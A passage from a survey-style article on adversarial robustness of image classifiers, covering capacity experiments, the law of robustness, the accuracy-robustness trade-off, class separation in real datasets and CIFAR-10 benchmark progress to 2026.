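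For images, the list of perturbations is far too long, because plain boosting keeps a weight for every item on it. Searching for the misclassified perturbations instead of listing them all requires solving the inner maximisation again. The result is also consistent with the hardness of robustly learning degree-2 threshold functions, because their perturbation sets can be just as large and because boosting is improper.

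### When the attacker faces the hard problem

Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed tasks in which small adversarial changes exist but no polynomial-time attacker can find them without breaking standard cryptography. One approach attaches to each input a digital signature made with a secret key. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match its content, so an attacker would have to forge a signature, which is possible with unlimited time but not with realistic resources.

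Such a classifier is not robust by the usual definition, which counts every adversarial example, whether or not anyone can find it. The 2019 paper suggests that this definition may be stricter than security requires. But the objection about artificial tasks applies here too, since ordinary photographs carry no signatures. Attackers of standard image networks also face no comparable obstacle, because they can usually find an adversarial example in a few gradient steps.

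## Whether robust models must be larger and less accurate

Robust learning can also fail because the hypothesis class contains no robust classifier. This can happen when a neural network is too small, and then neither more data nor a better attack will help. There may also be tasks on which every highly accurate classifier is fragile, whatever its size.

### Capacity experiments

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, doubling the number of filters and hidden units each time. The smallest had about 13,000 weights. The small networks could learn the ordinary task but not the robust one. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) takes the network sizes from the published curves. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 weights, and reached about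 95% at 3 million.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputed that size was the reason, arguing that the published robust networks left some of their capacity unused and that spare capacity makes a network less robust.

Later experiments on CIFAR-10 favour larger networks, but the gains are modest. Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). With PGD training and no extra images, a network with 36 million weights had 50.80% robust accuracy and one with 186 million had 52.91%. Their best recipe gave 56.82% at 186 million weights and 57.14% at 267 million, according to the leaderboard figures in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). The gains may be small because the training set was fixed at 50,000 photographs, since in Bartoldson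 and colleagues' scaling law the best model size grows with the number of images.

### Tasks with no simple robust classifier

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proved that a task can have a simple accurate classifier but no simple robust one. In the paper's first example, each of n inputs equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign with probability 0.49. With n = 40,000, the sum of the inputs averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. An adversary that can change each input by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000.

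No other linear classifier is robust here either. A classifier that uses a single input is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack, because a change of 0.5 cannot flip the sign of a 1. Adding up three inputs raises ordinary accuracy to 51.5%. But the adversary can shift the sum by 1.5, so the classifier is right under attack only when all three inputs have the correct sign, which happens 13% of the time. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict for linear classifiers, but rounding the inputs first removes the conflict, as in Schmidt and colleagues' binary model.

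Rounding adds very little complexity, so Nakkiran also gives an example with an exponential gap. Like Degwekar and colleagues' label bit, one fragile number reveals the label g(z), where z is a string of n random bits. If an adversary erases that number, the classifier must compute g from z, and no algorithm that runs in less than exponential time can predict g noticeably better than guessing.

A counting argument shows how large a network this could require. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, but a network of fixed design with p weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^(32p) of them. Most functions therefore need at least 2^n/32 weights, or about 4 × 10^28 for n = 100.

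Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but points out that g only has to be too hard for the networks in use. Photographs may well contain fragile clues to their labels, but people recognise objects without them, which suggests that the rest of the image is not prohibitively hard to interpret.

### The cost of a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke gave a more general reason to expect robust models to be large. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in a model's output and the Euclidean distance between the corresponding inputs. If a classifier with Lipschitz constant L outputs +1 or −1 on the training points, moving a point by less than 1/L cannot change the sign of its output.

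Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Up to constants and logarithms, they proved that

L ≥ √(nd/p).

Fitting n training points usually takes about n parameters, but doing so with a fixed Lipschitz constant takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A network with a hundredth as many parameters would need a Lipschitz constant about ten times as large.

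For random labels of +1 and −1, the argument goes as follows.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions such a function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. It can therefore match at least one of the two labels only on a share of inputs no larger than about e^(−d/L²).
2. The probability that it fits all n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p bounded parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms.
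4. The probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least nd/L².

The law is nearly the best possible, because a smooth bump around each training point fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters.

The result depends on three assumptions. The parameters must be bounded, which is reasonable for real networks. The labels must be noisy, because otherwise a small smooth function might fit them perfectly. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property used in step 1. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, but nobody has established it for photographs.

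Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They assumed that MNIST images vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions instead of 784, so the law requires about 1 to 10 million weights. The robust networks had 0.2 to 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion, far above the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet. With its 14 million images, that gives 560 million weights, a size that researchers had already reached. The prediction depends too much on the assumed dimension to show that ImageNet networks are too small.

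The law also becomes weaker when less is assumed about the inputs. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extends it to data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original rate still holds if the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of training points. For CIFAR-10 this limit is about 3 million, and robust networks are many times larger. Above the limit, Peter's formula guarantees only that a smooth fit needs about n√d parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 2.8 million instead of 154 million. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does not assume isoperimetry. According to Peter, its bound for inputs in a bounded region is √(n/p), without the factor of d.

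The law also concerns training error and Euclidean smoothness, while the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images in the L∞ norm. Peter cites a 2023 result that random features, a simple kind of model, stay fragile however large they get. The law doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise, which may be one reason early stopping helps against robust overfitting.

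### Exponential lower bounds

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that a ReLU network needs only about Nd weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, to classify N well-separated training points in d dimensions robustly. To be robust on new points as well, it may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even if a linear rule separates the classes.

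Their construction places points on a grid. The first d − 1 coordinates give the position on the grid, and the last is slightly above 0.5 for one class and slightly below it for the other. The linear rule uses only the last coordinate. An adversary can move that coordinate to exactly 0.5, so a robust classifier has to determine the label from the grid position. If the labels follow no pattern, the network must in effect memorise them. With ten values per coordinate and d = 101, there are 10^100 positions, and the theorem requires about 5 × 10^16 weights, ignoring a constant.

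The theorem shows that some assignment of labels is this hard, and a typical hard assignment gives neighbouring positions unrelated labels. Photographs have far more structure. Li and colleagues consider data that lie on a k-dimensional curved surface inside the d-dimensional space. The required size is then exponential in k instead of d. They conjecture that the limited expressive power of practical networks explains their poor robust accuracy.

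### One strong feature and many weak ones

A larger model would not help if the task made accuracy and robustness incompatible. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed such a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features, for instance 10,000, each equal 0.03y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

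The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches that of y 99.87% of the time. An adversary with a radius of 0.06 can shift the mean to −0.03y, which reduces this to 0.13%. The strong feature is too large for the adversary to flip its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy on both unaltered and attacked inputs.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both, because a classifier cannot tell whether someone has altered its input. The table treats the average of the weak features as always right before the attack and always wrong after it.

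| Strong and weak features | Share of unaltered inputs | Right answer | Share of attacked inputs | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 95% | what both indicate | 5% | the opposite |
| Disagree | 5% | follow the weak features | 95% | follow the strong feature |

When the features disagree, following the strong one gains up to 95 percentage points of robust accuracy and loses up to 5 points of ordinary accuracy, a ratio of 19 to 1. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. These limits hold for classifiers of any size, even with unlimited data.

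Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST with linear classifiers. Standard training gave a robust classifier when it used only the pixels that predict the label fairly well. Adding weaker pixels raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robustness. They also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets.

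### Are real classes far enough apart?

The example works because an adversary can make inputs from one class look like inputs from the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked whether this is possible for real images by measuring the smallest L∞ distance between training images with different labels.

| Dataset | Radius | Smallest distance between classes |
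|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues found a few such images in Restricted ImageNet too.)

If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust at radius r, because a perturbation within that radius leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other. The separation between classes in CIFAR-10 gives r = 0.106, more than three times the usual radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly, and is not inherent. In their experiments, adding dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the gap between training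 and test accuracy.

However, Yang and colleagues measured separation only in samples, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee robustness on the whole distribution. This limitation is serious in high dimensions. Among 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' task, every pair with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the adversary can change each feature by only 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier for that task is both 99% accurate and robust on new examples.

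Another objection, from Li and colleagues, is that the nearest-member classifier may be too complicated for a network of practical size. For data on a k-dimensional surface, their lower bound on the number of weights is proportional to (s√(d/k))^(−k/2), where s is the distance between classes and d is the input dimension. For MNIST, with the measured distance s = 0.737, d = 784 and k = 10, roughly the published estimate, the bound is far below one weight, so it rules out no network. For CIFAR-10, again at the measured distance, it exceeds one weight only if the images vary in about 140 dimensions or more. So the separation of the classes and the exponential bounds leave open whether a practical network can be both accurate and robust on photographs.

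### The best image classifiers in 2026

Over the past nine years, accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy on attacked images have both risen. The table shows leading CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255. The 2021 figures come from an updated version of *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
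| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| Top of the leaderboard, March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Top of Bunzel's comparison, 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The first network was tested only against a 20-step PGD attack, so its true robustness is probably lower than the figure in the table. The 2026 figure falls to 73.10% under the adapted attack mentioned earlier. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

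The loss of ordinary accuracy has also shrunk. The 2017 network design reached 95.2% with standard training, 7.9 points more than with adversarial training. The 2026 network is 1.6 points below that 95.2%, but the best standard networks have also improved since 2017.

Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. The leading CIFAR-100 model has 42.66% accuracy under attack, and the adversarially trained CLIP model reached 60.0% on ImageNet at half the perturbation radius.

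When the network and data stay fixed, there is still a clear trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method SSAT had 66.79% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 18.83% under AutoAttack, while LIET had 50.47% and 26.64%. Weight averaging, which made PGD training much more robust on CIFAR-10, lowered its ordinary accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. The progress in the table therefore came from easing the trade-off with more images, larger networks and longer training, but each training recipe still involves a choice between the two kinds of accuracy.

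### Do generated images inflate the scores?

Much of this progress depends on generated training images. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images in 2020. Huang and colleagues reached 57.71% in 2026, also without extra images, though with a much smaller network. If generated images inflate the scores, the improvement since 2020 may be smaller than it looks.

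Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large generated datasets give networks what they call an implicit information advantage, because the networks effectively train on near-duplicates of the test images. They found that these datasets contain images much more similar to the test images than the original training photographs are, and that robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on about 1% of the generated images, chosen for their similarity to the test set, could give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

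However, the diffusion models behind the results described earlier learned only from the training photographs, so they could not have copied the test set. Among fifty million generated images, 1,000 times the number of original training images, some will resemble any given test image by chance. If the generator covers the whole distribution equally well, accuracy would improve just as much on new images from the same source, and the test score would be a fair estimate of it. The 1% experiment doesn't rule this out, because choosing those images required access to the test set.

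*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) had earlier found that realistic images help even when they are not selected by their similarity to test images. It sorted six million generated images into ten groups by how closely they resembled the real distribution, then trained a network on each group together with the CIFAR-10 photographs. The closest group gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy than the least close. This supports the view that realistic images improve generalisation, at least within CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 scores may still overstate robustness on photographs from other sources, which the generated images do not cover. Testing the leading models on newly collected images would help settle the dispute.

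### The task or the method

Comparing networks with people suggests how much of the remaining error comes from present methods and how much from the task. On CIFAR-10, the best networks misclassify about 25% of attacked images and people about 10%. The difference of about 15 points looks like a limit of present methods, because the attacked images usually still contain enough information for people to identify the object. The other 10 points may come from the task itself, since perturbations within a radius of 8/255 may make some small images ambiguous. This division is only approximate because the attacks target networks, and an attack designed to fool people might lower human accuracy too.

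Most of the original drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs also seems to have come from the training methods, since it shrank as they improved. A small part may be permanent if standard networks gain accuracy from weakly predictive features that an adversary can reverse, as in Tsipras and colleagues' example, because a robust network has to give those features up. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people already ignore such features, which may be why networks outperform people on some benchmarks.

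Robust models probably need to be somewhat larger, because their decision boundary has to stay clear of a region around each image. On MNIST, the increase was large but manageable. The argument for an exponential increase depends on labels with far less structure than those of photographs. For larger images, better results have usually come from combining larger networks with more training images, so the evidence is too weak to say how much of the current shortfall comes from network size.
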